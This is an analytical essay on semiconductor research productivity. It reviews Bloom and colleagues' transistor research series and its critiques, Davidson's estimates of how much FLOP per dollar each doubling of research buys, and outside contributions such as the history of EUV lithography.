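Between 1971 and 2014, effective researchers increased by a factor of about 18.6. The continuous growth rate is ln(18.6)/43 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent a year, so research effort doubled about every ten years. A transistor count that doubles every two years grows at 0.693/2 = 0.35, or 35 percent a year. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the research effort:

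research productivity = growth rate of transistor count / effective researchers

With research effort in 1971 set to 1, research productivity was 0.35/1 = 0.35 in 1971 and 0.35/18.6 = 0.019 in 2014. It fell by 6.8 percent a year, exactly as fast as research effort grew.

The two rates match because Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew by 35 percent every year. The fall in research productivity, and any error in that figure, therefore comes entirely from the research series. Bloom and colleagues argue that a slowdown in Moore's law would only strengthen their finding. Flamm found such a slowdown in the prices of memory chips, Intel processors and chips made by foundries. If the true growth rate had halved by 2014, research productivity would have fallen 37-fold instead of 18.6-fold.

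Bloom and colleagues also measured output without counting transistors, using growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of an industry's output growth that growth in its labour, capital and materials cannot explain. They compared this measure for American semiconductor manufacturing from 1975 to 2011 with research done five years earlier. Research productivity fell by about 4.5 percent a year with either of two alternative wage adjustments.

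The next table compares their estimates for transistor counts. The eightfold figure comes from the published paper, as cited in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues.

| Version of the series, 1971–2014 | Rise in effective researchers | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Published: headline | 18× | 6.8% |
| Published: every firm weighted by patents | 8× | 4.8% |
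| Published: wages grow one point faster | 12× | 5.8% |
| Published: GDP per person instead of wages | 11× | 5.6% |
| Draft: baseline | 78× | 10.1% |
| Draft: narrow, no equipment makers | 25× | 7.5% |
| Draft: broad, with equipment makers | 89× | 10.4% |

The choice of firms matters much more than the choice of wages. The draft's baseline left out AT&T, IBM and other conglomerates, and Bloom and colleagues said at the time that this might overstate the growth. They later added conglomerates by patent share, and the measured rise fell from 78-fold to 18-fold. If nothing else changed between the versions, the added firms must have done at least three times as much chip research in 1971 as all the firms in the draft combined.

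### Which firms belong in the count

Bloom, Jones and colleagues published the spreadsheets and programs behind these numbers in *Data and Code for: Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, so critics could rework them. The blogger behind Nintil objects to putting a foundry like TSMC in the same total as Broadcom, Qualcomm and Analog Devices. He asks whether Broadcom has ever made a chip that appears on a chart of Moore's law. He also wonders why ASML is listed with the chip companies instead of the equipment makers.

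This objection is fair if the aim is to explain transistor density, because Qualcomm's engineers can design a better phone chip without making any transistor smaller. He tried to answer it by recalculating for TSMC and its suppliers, which leaves out chip designers. The number of effective researchers still rose about eightfold, so he concludes that the original finding stands and that no plausible choice of firms would give constant research productivity.

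He notes that his result agrees with the eightfold rise in the paper's narrow series, but his covers a shorter period. Over his 20 years, it implies growth of 10.5 percent a year, more than twice the narrow series' 4.8 percent. A likely reason is that TSMC took over work from other companies. When a chip designer closes or sells its factories and becomes TSMC's customer, TSMC's research grows partly by replacing research elsewhere. Measuring one successful foundry therefore probably overstates the industry's research growth.

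The blogger also adjusted for inflation instead of wages and again found a rise of about eightfold. However, he divided by 1.8 when he should have divided by 1.555, since he puts inflation over the period at 55.5 percent. The correct division gives a rise of about tenfold. A forecaster who measures research inputs in inflation-adjusted dollars should therefore expect faster growth than one who measures them in researchers, even if both use the same accounts.

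Intel raises a different problem because it spends so much more than the others. Its research budget grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD's grew 2.4-fold. Yet by the blogger's comparison, AMD's processors became six times as fast on a single-threaded speed test from 2016 to 2020, while Intel's became only 1.5 times as fast. He suggests that Intel may have become worse at research, which would lower the industry's average research productivity even if good ideas were no harder to find.

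The comparison is too favorable to AMD. TSMC makes AMD's newer processors, so AMD's accounts leave out the research behind their transistors. AMD also started well behind Intel and, as the blogger acknowledges, may have learned from it. But he is right that the series cannot separate the effect of a harder problem from that of a less capable company. A forecaster who expects new research money to go to better-run firms could reasonably expect more from it than the historical average.

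### Percentage growth as the benchmark

Other critics accept the count of researchers but question what Bloom and colleagues compare it with. The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, responded to an early version that gave a 25-fold rise in researchers. He points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a far bigger step than going from one to two, so he isn't surprised that it takes 25 times as many researchers. His 32 million assumes 25 doublings, which would take 50 years at the usual pace. The published series covers 43 years, enough for about 21 doublings, or a roughly three-millionfold increase, but his argument works just as well with the smaller number.

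Guzey and colleagues quantify this objection by calculating the change in research productivity from 1971 to 2014 in two ways, using the same data on chips and researchers. If each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, yearly research output grew about 1.16 million-fold. Dividing that by the 18-fold rise in researchers gives a 64,000-fold increase in productivity.

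In a September 2021 reply, which Guzey and colleagues published with their critique, Bloom and colleagues wrote that ideas have no natural unit, so they chose the one that fits exponential growth, which is what raises living standards. They had already conceded in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

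For a compute forecast, the percentage measure is more convenient because forecasters also count progress in doublings. Switching to fixed amounts wouldn't reduce the research needed for the next doubling, and it would leave most of the growth in yearly output unexplained. More researchers would account for an 18-fold increase, and research productivity would have to rise 26 percent a year to account for the rest. That rise could come from better computers for chip design, from other fields or from earlier chip research, and the choice of unit doesn't show which.

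### How far the 18-fold figure could fall

Guzey and colleagues also argue that four adjustments could turn the 18-fold rise into a 50% fall. They present this as an exercise and consider it implausible that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant.

They first weight each firm's research by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, which gives the eightfold rise in the paper's narrow series. Only about a tenth of Intel's patents in the 2010s were in semiconductors. They then suppose that the number of uses for semiconductors doubled, with more research going into solar cells, sensors and other products that don't help processors. This halves the rise to fourfold, or 3.2 percent a year. A downward adjustment is plausible, but the factor of two is a guess.

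The third adjustment is for talent. If software companies drew the best people away from chipmaking, the typical semiconductor researcher might have slipped from the top 0.25 percent of ability to the top 0.75 percent. Using studies that followed mathematically gifted young Americans into their careers, Guzey and colleagues estimate that this drop would leave the typical researcher with a quarter as many ideas, which would cancel the remaining fourfold rise.

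Bloom and colleagues say their method already covers this because less able researchers earn less and so count for less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay varies enough. Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates. But underpaid researchers of exceptional ability distort the growth rate only if their share of the workforce has changed, and one salary from 1976 doesn't show that it has. The fourfold loss also requires the whole field to have shifted from one narrow band of ability to another.

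Finally, they suppose that older and more bureaucratic companies need twice as many researchers for the same result. This would help explain why research productivity fell, but it would not make the fall smaller. Companies still had to pay the extra researchers, and if the bureaucracy remains, they will have to do so for the next doubling too. Only the first two adjustments clearly concern which research to count, and together they still leave a fourfold rise.

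In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that as many researchers of constant quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. Their critics also think the number grew, so the disagreement is about how much.

Duplicated work could also reduce the effective increase. When several companies work on the same problem, twice as many researchers may produce fewer than twice as many ideas. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ below one. The 2017 draft uses λ = 1 and describes halving the growth rate as an extreme adjustment. Halving it corresponds to λ = 0.5, which would reduce the 18.6-fold rise to 4.3-fold (the square root of 18.6).

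### Research outside the accounts

Leaving research out of the series distorts its growth rate only if the missing share changes over time, as it did when AT&T and IBM were omitted. If Bloom and colleagues had missed half of all chip research in both 1971 and 2014, they would have found the same growth rate as if they had counted all of it.

Research at private companies is one likely gap, since Compustat draws mainly on firms that publish accounts for investors. Start-ups add little to the series until they list their shares or a larger company buys them, and then their research can appear all at once. Research at Huawei, which has no stock market listing, is also easy to miss.

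Company accounts also omit most publicly funded research. *Understanding the Global Semiconductor R&D Landscape*, a study proposal by Khan, Ahn and colleagues, lists public programmes in the United States, the European Union, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. These include Japanese support for domestic research on 2-nanometre chips and work on energy-efficient logic funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The proposal gives no comparable spending totals, so it can't show whether the public share has grown. If governments paid for a larger share in the 1970s than in 2014, total research grew more slowly than company research.

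Reported research spending also misses some equipment costs because of accounting rules. A company that buys a lithography machine to develop a new process may record it as capital spending and spread the cost over several years. If the machine later makes chips for sale, part of its cost never appears as research. Development on production equipment has probably become more expensive as the machines have. If so, reported research spending understates the growth in effort.

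The accounts also include work that does little for computing, such as research on radio chips for phones. They may count relevant research long before it affects a product. This delay affects the level of research more than its growth rate. If research takes five years to reach the market and grows at 6.8 percent a year, the research behind today's chips is about 29 percent smaller than today's research, but it has grown at the same rate.

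### Research spending after 2014

The published series ends in 2014, before the rise in demand for AI chips. Davidson's estimate of about $80 billion for 2022, mentioned earlier, is a more recent indication of the industry's size. That would pay for about 860,000 effective researchers at the 2015 graduate income of $92,898, or somewhat fewer at 2022 incomes. The number of effective researchers rose 18.6-fold from 1971 to 2014. If it had kept growing by 6.8 percent a year, the rise since 1971 would have reached 32-fold by 2022.

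Confirming that projection with the $80 billion figure would require a 2014 total for the same companies and activities. Adding the figure to the end of the series would count the spending of any newly included firm as growth in research. It has also become harder to decide which spending to include, because Google and Amazon now design AI chips but do most of their research on other things. Including their whole research budgets would make semiconductor research seem to have surged when they started designing chips. Patent shares could be used to separate out some of their chip work, as they are for IBM, although class H01L would probably miss much of the circuit design.

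## How much improvement each doubling of research has bought

A forecaster can use records of hardware progress and of research to calculate how many doublings of FLOP per dollar have accompanied each doubling of research. Davidson estimates about five for GPUs by dividing one growth rate by another. An economic model determines which growth rates to divide, and the result measures the effect of research only if research caused the progress.

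### A model in which progress gets harder

Economists usually use the semi-endogenous growth model for this. Charles Jones, a co-author of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", introduced its central equation in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies, and others later applied it to hardware, farming and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. For a technology with performance A and annual research I, the equation is:

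yearly increase in A = θ × A^φ × I^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work and can stay at 1 for now. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. Faster computers help engineers design the next chip, which raises φ. Engineers also tend to find the easiest improvements first, which lowers it.

If φ is 1, each researcher raises A by a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues rejected this assumption, and they point out that it implies a subsidy that permanently increased the number of researchers would permanently raise the growth rate. If φ is 0, each researcher adds a fixed amount to A, however advanced the technology already is. If φ is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds a larger amount as A grows, but a smaller percentage. This is how research productivity in chips could fall 18-fold when Bloom and colleagues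 measured percentage growth and rise 64,000-fold when Guzey and colleagues counted transistors.

To get from one year's research to all research so far, set λ to 1, divide both sides by A^φ and add up over time. If A was close to zero when the research began, this gives:

A^(1−φ) = (1−φ) × θ × C

Here C is cumulative research, and φ has to be below 1. Raising both sides to the power 1/(1−φ) gives the working rule:

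A = constant × C^r, where r = 1/(1−φ)

Doubling C multiplies A by 2^r, so A doubles r times. A's growth rate is therefore r times C's.

With Davidson's r of 5.2, φ is about 0.81, and each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes 2^(1/5.2) ≈ 1.14 times as much research as the one before. If r were 1, it would take twice as much.

The rule also shows why research budgets have to keep growing to keep FLOP per dollar growing at the same rate. If cumulative research grows 5.4 percent a year, the total so far equals about 18.5 years of research at the current budget. If the industry froze its budget, the total would double in 18.5 years, and by then each year's research would add only 2.7 percent to it. Growth of FLOP per dollar would have slowed from 28 to 14 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so fast in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research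 quickly and used up the easier ideas.

Davidson writes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that economists typically consider this model the best. He explains in a footnote that by "best" he means it broadly fits the evidence and has no glaring flaws, and he does not consider it well confirmed.

### Duplicated work

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or if some steps must wait for the results of others. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies that year's progress by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

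If research grows at a steady rate g, A eventually grows at λg/(1−φ), so Erdil and colleagues define r as λ/(1−φ). Davidson instead defines r as 1/(1−φ) and multiplies it by the growth of cumulative research after an adjustment for duplication. The two definitions agree when λ is 1, as Davidson in effect assumes in his main calculation.

Data from a long period of steady growth can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/(1−φ), not λ and φ separately. A ratio of 5.2 is compatible with a λ of 1 and a φ of 0.81, but also with a λ of 0.5 and a φ of 0.90. The difference matters when research budgets rise suddenly. If annual research doubled overnight, growth in FLOP per dollar would initially rise from 28 percent a year to 56 percent with a λ of 1, but only to 40 percent with a λ of 0.5.

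### Davidson's calculation

For research inputs, Davidson uses Bloom and colleagues' series that weights every firm by its patents and includes equipment makers. He adjusts it for inflation instead of wages and extends it past 2015 using recent growth rates. For output, he reads FLOP per dollar in 1970, 2008 and 2018 off a chart in the appendix to Bio Anchors and takes GPU figures from Epoch AI. The table's last column, which is not in his report, shows the growth of cumulative research over the whole period in doublings.

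| Period | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar | r | Doublings of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| GPUs, 2006–2022 | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 | 1.2 |

These four estimates are not independent, because all three rows depend on the same three values of FLOP per dollar, and the figures for 1970–2018 are averages of those for the two shorter periods. If the true 2008 value were half what Davidson read off the chart, r for 2008–2018 would rise from 4.3 to 5.5, but r for 1970–2008 would barely change.

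The GPU row has the same input growth as the row above it, although it covers six more years, so the difference between 4.3 and 5.2 comes entirely from the output figures. Davidson says in a footnote that cumulative research is currently growing at about 6 percent a year, which would lower the GPU estimate to 4.7. Cumulative research only slightly more than doubled from 2006 to 2022, so the GPU estimate covers little more than one doubling.

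Davidson takes 5.2 as his median because that estimate is recent and specific to GPUs. He thinks r could be higher if returns recover to their long-run average, or lower if they are now worse than in 2008–2018. In his full model, r also falls towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches physical limits. He calls the numbers in this part of his report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

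A constant r explains only part of the slowdown after 2008. Growth in cumulative research fell from 8.5 to 5.4 percent. With r constant at 7.1, growth in FLOP per dollar would have fallen from 61 to 38 percent, but it fell to 23 percent. Slower growth in research therefore accounts for about 60 percent of the drop, and the rest appears in the table as a lower r. Davidson considers this partial success some reason to prefer the model to a simple extrapolation of prices.

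### Other outputs and other research totals

The next table repeats Davidson's division for other measures of progress and research, with figures from earlier sections converted to continuous growth rates. Where only the growth rate of annual research is available, the table uses it in place of the growth rate of cumulative research. The two rates are equal if research has grown at a constant rate for long enough.

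| Output | Research | Growth of output | Growth of research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU FLOP per dollar (Davidson) | Semiconductor industry | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |
| 16-bit FLOP per dollar (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | Semiconductor industry | 34% | 5.4% | 6.4 |
| Inference speed, all changes (Dally) | Semiconductor industry | 71% | 5.4% | 13 |
| Inference speed, manufacturing process only (Dally) | Semiconductor industry | 9% | 5.4% | 1.7 |
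| Transistors per chip (Bloom and colleagues) | Effective researchers | 35% | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| GPU FLOP per dollar (Davidson) | Nvidia only | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |

Dally's figures measure speed, while Davidson's measure speed per dollar, so the two are not directly interchangeable. A forecaster who expects little further gain from lower-precision number formats or larger dies should use a lower r than the value calculated from a period when both were contributing.

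The close match between 5.1 for transistors and 5.2 for GPUs is mostly luck. The transistor figure is based on transistor counts and the number of researchers from 1971 to 2014, while the GPU figure is based on prices and inflation-adjusted spending from 2006 to 2022. Bloom and colleagues' alternative research series would give between 3.4 and 7.3 for transistors, depending mainly on which firms each series includes.

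In the last row, the ratio falls to 2.0 because Nvidia's own research budget grew by 14 percent a year from 2005 to 2021. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures of research often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a smaller base. The low ratio does not mean that Nvidia's engineers are less productive than others, and Nvidia's budget leaves out research by the foundries and equipment makers it depends on. A value of r is valid only with the measure of research used to calculate it. Multiplying 5.2 by the growth of Nvidia's budget, for example, would give growth in FLOP per dollar of 73 percent a year, when the actual figure was 28 percent.

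### Learning curves

The same price record fits an explanation that doesn't mention research. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aircraft, proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This relation is called a learning curve, or Wright's law. People who make more of a product have more chances to find out what goes wrong, and in a chip factory that includes whatever ruins the wafers. As a formula:

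cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

B is a constant, and each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.5, the cost falls by 29 percent per doubling.

The formula has the same form as the rule for research, but with production as the input. If the learning comes from production, more research would do little to lower prices unless factories also made more chips, and a surge in orders would make chips cheaper even if research budgets stayed the same.

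Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with several rivals on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors and memory chips. One rival was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production or research. For each technology and year, they fitted each law to the earlier data alone and used it to predict later costs. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. The errors varied in size about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

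The two laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cost falls at a continuous rate m while cumulative production grows at a rate g, plotting cost against production gives a learning curve with w = m/g. If m were 28 percent and g were 56 percent, w would be 0.5, whether or not production caused any of the decline. Nagy and colleagues calculated m/g for each of their technologies and found that it closely matched the w they measured directly.

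Sahal's arithmetic applies to research too. Any quantity that grew by 5.4 percent a year from 2006 to 2022 would have an r of 5.2 for GPU price-performance, even if it had nothing to do with chips.

Nagy and colleagues also tested a law that uses annual instead of cumulative production, to represent savings from operating on a larger scale. Its forecasts were worse over short horizons but not much worse overall, so some of what looks like learning may come from larger factories. They dropped another law, which combined time with cumulative production, because it fitted past costs well but predicted later ones badly. They took this as a sign that learning is hard to separate from other causes of progress.

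None of the laws compared included research spending, so the comparison doesn't show that production matters more than research. Cumulative production may partly stand in for research, since chip sales pay for laboratories. Causation can also run the other way, because customers buy more chips when research makes them cheaper, which raises cumulative production.

An informal comparison by a commenter in an online forum did include investment. The commenter had an AI model plot Moore's law up to 2010 against several measures. The calendar year fitted slightly better than cumulative investment, and the combined total of each year's revenue and investment fitted poorly. Shifting the investment series by three years made no important difference. The plots are too rough to favour calendar time over cumulative investment, but they do show that the two fit similarly well. The commenter expected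 cumulative investment to fit better after 2010, but only because companies cut investment as Moore's law faltered, in which case the good fit would show progress affecting investment.

### Does the slowdown separate research from time?

Steady trends can't distinguish the explanations, but growth in both research and FLOP per dollar slowed after 2008. Suppose that causes unrelated to chip research add a constant a to the yearly growth of FLOP per dollar:

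growth of FLOP per dollar = a + r × growth of cumulative research

One period gives one equation with two unknowns, a and r. Davidson solves for r by setting a to zero. Using both of Davidson's periods gives two equations, 61 = a + 8.5r and 23 = a + 5.4r, and solving them gives r = 12.3 and a = −43 percent. This implies that without chip research, FLOP per dollar would have fallen by about a third every year, which makes no sense.

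Growth in FLOP per dollar slowed too much to fit this equation with any positive a. Either the returns to research fell or the other causes also weakened. Both are plausible, because processor clock rates stalled a few years before 2008, and cheaper computing had previously come partly from faster clocks. The slowdown is still mild evidence against the view that progress depends only on calendar time, which predicts no change. But it is a single episode, and companies may have slowed their research because they expected less from it.

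### Statistical uncertainty

More frequent data would help less than one might expect. Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014. Research grew 5.15 percent a year and total factor productivity grew 1.41 percent, so dividing productivity growth by research growth gives 0.27. A fuller statistical model, which allows for random variation from year to year, gave a similar ratio of 0.25.

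The fuller model, however, could not show that research had any effect. If extra research made no difference (λ = 0), adding research to the model would still improve the fit by at least this much about 13 percent of the time. An effect is hard to detect because research and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. For estimating λ and φ separately, the 67 yearly observations carried only about as much information as three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes research drove American productivity must have other reasons to believe it.

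For chips, λ is surely above zero, because nobody could have built an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine without years of research. But we can't infer from this how far above zero it is, and the statistical problem is at least as bad as for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew by the same percentage every year, which removes any yearly variation that could have helped us estimate λ.

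Simply dividing the growth rates can also give the wrong ratio. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes by having versions play each other. They measured research by the number of tests per day and progress by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well. Progress grew 55 percent a year and testing 23 percent, so dividing them gives a ratio of 2.4. The fuller model gave 0.83, about a third as much. In this case they did find statistically significant evidence that research mattered, because testing rose and fell instead of growing smoothly.

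Erdil and colleagues list Davidson's estimate as an example of simple division. This is a little unfair, since he divides by the growth of cumulative research, which works better when research growth changes, if λ is 1. Annual research grew by only about 4 percent a year from 2000 to 2020, and dividing by that would have given 7 instead of 5.2. An error as large as the one for Stockfish would put the true r for GPUs near 1.7. That seems unlikely, because chip research grew much more evenly than chess testing, but Erdil and colleagues did not analyse hardware, so their survey doesn't test this directly.

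Their results for fields with very little data give a better idea of the likely uncertainty. For programs that solve logic problems called SAT problems, they had only one doubling time for progress, covering 1997 to 2018. Simple division gave an estimate of 4.2, while their model gave a median of 3.5 with a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 6.9. Even this interval assumes that the model is right and that the number of people publishing papers is a good measure of research.

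Davidson's long hardware series is almost as sparse, with three dates. The model has three unknowns (θ, φ and λ), and Erdil and colleagues show that finding all three requires output values for at least four dates, even without random variation. The long series therefore could not have yielded a value for λ.

### Evidence that would identify r

To measure the effect of research, an analyst needs research to change for a reason unrelated to how promising chip technology looks. Otherwise, the estimate of r will be too high if companies spend more when they expect a breakthrough, and too low if they spend more because the next node has turned out to be difficult. Economists therefore look for an instrument, something that affects progress only through its effect on research. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish but did not find a convincing candidate.

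A sudden change in research funding could be used to isolate the effect of research on chips. The change might come from a new tax credit for laboratories, or from a conglomerate cutting its chip research budget because of a recession in an unrelated industry it also serves. A subsidy that pays for factories as well as research would not work, because it also raises production, and any later fall in prices could come from manufacturing experience or economies of scale.

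Comparing firms would provide many more observations than studying the history of one industry. If a tax change raised research at some chip companies but not at others, economists could compare their later progress. But a chip designer benefits from its suppliers' research and sometimes from its rivals' ideas. Firms that did not expand their research would therefore improve too, and the comparison would understate the research's effect on the whole industry.

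The order of events could also help, because research should come before the progress it causes, but we could detect the delay only if research rose or fell abruptly. When the series are smooth, a delay does not change the growth rate of research, so it leaves r unchanged.

The AI boom has produced some uneven growth of this kind. By Davidson's figures, Nvidia's research budget grew by 19 percent a year from 2016 to 2021 and ASML's by 17 percent, while TSMC's grew by only 4 to 5 percent. An analyst could check whether progress in chip design then sped up more than progress in TSMC's manufacturing. But demand for AI chips also raised Nvidia's production, and Nvidia probably spent more on design partly because specialised circuits looked so promising. So even if design clearly sped up, the cause could be learning from higher production or better technical opportunities, rather than more research.

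## Contributions from outside the semiconductor industry

Davidson estimates that each doubling of research brings 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar, and he attributes the entire gain to the chip industry. Part of the gain came from spillovers, which are benefits to one industry from research that another industry or the public paid for. If those benefits would have arrived regardless of how much chip companies spent, each further doubling of chip research will bring fewer than 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar.

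The spillover from another industry is whatever its inputs are worth to chipmakers above their price, plus any knowledge that nobody charged for. Chipmakers pay for their lenses, chemicals and software, and the prices cover at least some of the suppliers' research, so buying an input doesn't by itself make it a spillover. No company records the extra value or the free knowledge, so the evidence consists of case histories and rough totals of public spending.

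### What other fields supplied

Lithography shows most clearly how chipmaking depends on other industries. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. Finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength, which can require a new light source, new optics and a new photoresist. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) lists suppliers of parts and materials for the latest machines, including the optics company Zeiss, the laser manufacturer TRUMPF and chemical companies such as Shin-Etsu and DuPont. Zeiss also makes microscopes and TRUMPF makes lasers that cut metal, so chipmakers benefit from research that customers in other markets helped pay for.

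Chip factories also need extremely clean air, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. In *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration* (2001), Sandia National Laboratories, which does defence research for the US government, claims to have invented the laminar-flow clean room. Filtered air moves through such a room in one direction and carries particles away.

Materials and factory automation mattered most when the industry moved to larger wafers. Flamm explains that processing a given area of silicon became more expensive with each node, and that larger wafers periodically brought the cost back down. The industry could use larger wafers only once crystal growers could make them and every machine in the factory could handle them. The last move, to 300-millimetre wafers, came around 2002. The industry expected 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre node, but Intel adopted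 that node in 2012 without them, and its processing costs rose.

Computing is harder to classify, because the savings in chip design that Flamm credits to cheaper computers are partly a delayed return on the industry's own research, while the physics and simulation methods often came from elsewhere. *Extreme EUV for Chip Manufacturing* (2016), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a project in which ASML used the public laboratory's plasma physics expertise and supercomputers to simulate light sources for its machines. The chip industry had supplied the processors and the laboratory supplied the physics, and there is no way to tell from the result how much each contributed.

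### Extreme ultraviolet lithography, from physics to production

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took 38 years to get from early experiments to products on sale. An EUV machine produces light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second with lasers. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine directs it with almost flawless mirrors in a vacuum.

VerWey starts the history in 1981, when American researchers began to test whether this light, which they then called soft X-rays, could form images for microscopes and telescopes. Some of the first tests took place at a NASA centre. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT began to consider using the light to make chips in 1984. When he presented an image two years later, he felt that his audience did not believe him. Researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories took a similar proposal to the US government in 1986. The reviewers answered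 that silicon circuits would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres.

Weapons and fusion laboratories had the skills to develop EUV lithography further. A group from Livermore's laser fusion programme proposed a complete system in 1988. Livermore worked on the reflective coatings and Sandia on ways to produce the light. DARPA started an advanced lithography programme in 1991, and a year later Intel approved $200 million for its own EUV research. From 1994 the US Department of Energy paid for a national EUV programme, but withdrew during budget cuts a few years later.

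Intel kept the researchers together and organised a consortium, EUV LLC, to take over the funding. In 1997 the consortium agreed to pay three national laboratories $250 million over three years to cover all their EUV costs, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). The partners later extended the agreement to 2005 and authorised up to $65 million more, as Sandia Lab News reported in *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005*.

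Sandia National Laboratories writes that industry paid for everything once the early research was done. This may be true of the American laboratories' EUV work, but public funding continued elsewhere. Japan and the European Commission funded consortia, and DARPA continued its programme until 2005, by which time it had spent about $1 billion on advanced lithography, including EUV. Intel's consortium also used equipment it had not paid to build. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, researchers tested components with EUV light from a publicly funded synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

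The consortium delivered a prototype before it closed in 2004, but a profitable machine was still far off. A keynote speaker predicted in 2005 that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". ASML sent prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006, and the New York centre used its machine to make the first full-field EUV test chips in 2008. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, the company then shipped a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010. VerWey gives its price as $120 million, compared with the $15 to $20 million that ASML and Nikon had quoted in 2001. Canon had already given up on EUV, and Nikon did the same in 2011.

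ASML then ran short of cash and turned to its customers. VerWey reports that in 2012 Intel committed $4 billion and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. Most of this money bought shares in ASML, which passed the money on to its existing shareholders. The three customers pledged about €1.4 billion for research, some of it on machines for 450-millimetre wafers. ASML also agreed to buy Cymer, a Californian maker of light sources, for $2.5 billion. The two companies solved the light source's remaining problems with help from TRUMPF. Chips made with EUV reached the market in 2019.

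The semiconductor industry probably paid most of the cost of EUV lithography, but it started late. ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality* describes two decades of development up to 2019, which leaves out the first 18 years of VerWey's history. Telephone companies and public laboratories did most of the work in those years, while many experts thought the idea was hopeless or unnecessary. A research record that starts with ASML's involvement would omit this work.

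Bloom and colleagues' record of chip research probably includes some work done outside the semiconductor industry. Intel's research spending presumably includes its payments to the national laboratories, so the record covers those researchers even though they worked for the government. It also covers some of AT&T's work, through the company's share of semiconductor patents. But it leaves out the Department of Energy's funding, and it probably misses TRUMPF, a family firm, and Zeiss, which belongs to a foundation.

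Until 2019, hardware would hardly have suffered without EUV. The industry had planned to adopt a new kind of lithography by 2005, but when none was ready, engineers found ways to print finer patterns with the older deep-ultraviolet machines. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 without it. Chipmakers could therefore have produced that node without EUV, but at a higher cost and with more defects. EUV's contribution is the difference between the two methods, which is much smaller than the value of all the chips that now depend on it.

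The long delay also affects the measured returns. Davidson's GPU estimate covers 2006 to 2022, so it includes much of the industry's spending on EUV but only about three years of products made with it. If that were the only mismatch, his estimate of 5.2 would be too low. But chips from that period also benefited from earlier research, including research outside the industry, so it is unclear whether the estimate is too low or too high overall.

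### Federal spending on chips and related fields

Public budgets give a rough idea of how much outside research there is. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Sparking Innovation* (2020), the consultancy Nathan Associates estimates that the US government spent $1.7 billion in 2019 on research specific to semiconductors and another $4.3 billion on related fields. American chip companies spent nearly $40 billion. The federal share of the total was therefore 4 percent, or 13 percent if the related fields are included.

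No official list of such programmes existed, so the consultants went through the budgets of four agencies and chose the relevant ones. Their criteria were broad enough that a programme could qualify if it might indirectly advance electronics, materials or AI. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's appendices, the National Science Foundation accounts for $2.7 billion of the $4.3 billion. About $1 billion of this is for physics, chemistry, mathematics and materials research, much of which has nothing to do with chips. The related fields also include a $13 million DARPA project on simulating social behaviour.

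The $1.7 billion also includes money for purposes other than making computing cheaper. About $510 million went to a Defense Department effort on "trusted and assured microelectronics", which is largely about a secure supply of chips for the military, and another $16 million went to atomic clocks.

The association also had an interest in the result, because a small federal contribution next to a large private one supports its request that Congress triple the specific funding and double the related funding. It claims that each federal dollar has added $16.50 to US economic output. This figure depends on a historical correlation between federal and private research spending, but a growing chip market could have produced that correlation by giving both the government and companies more reason to spend.

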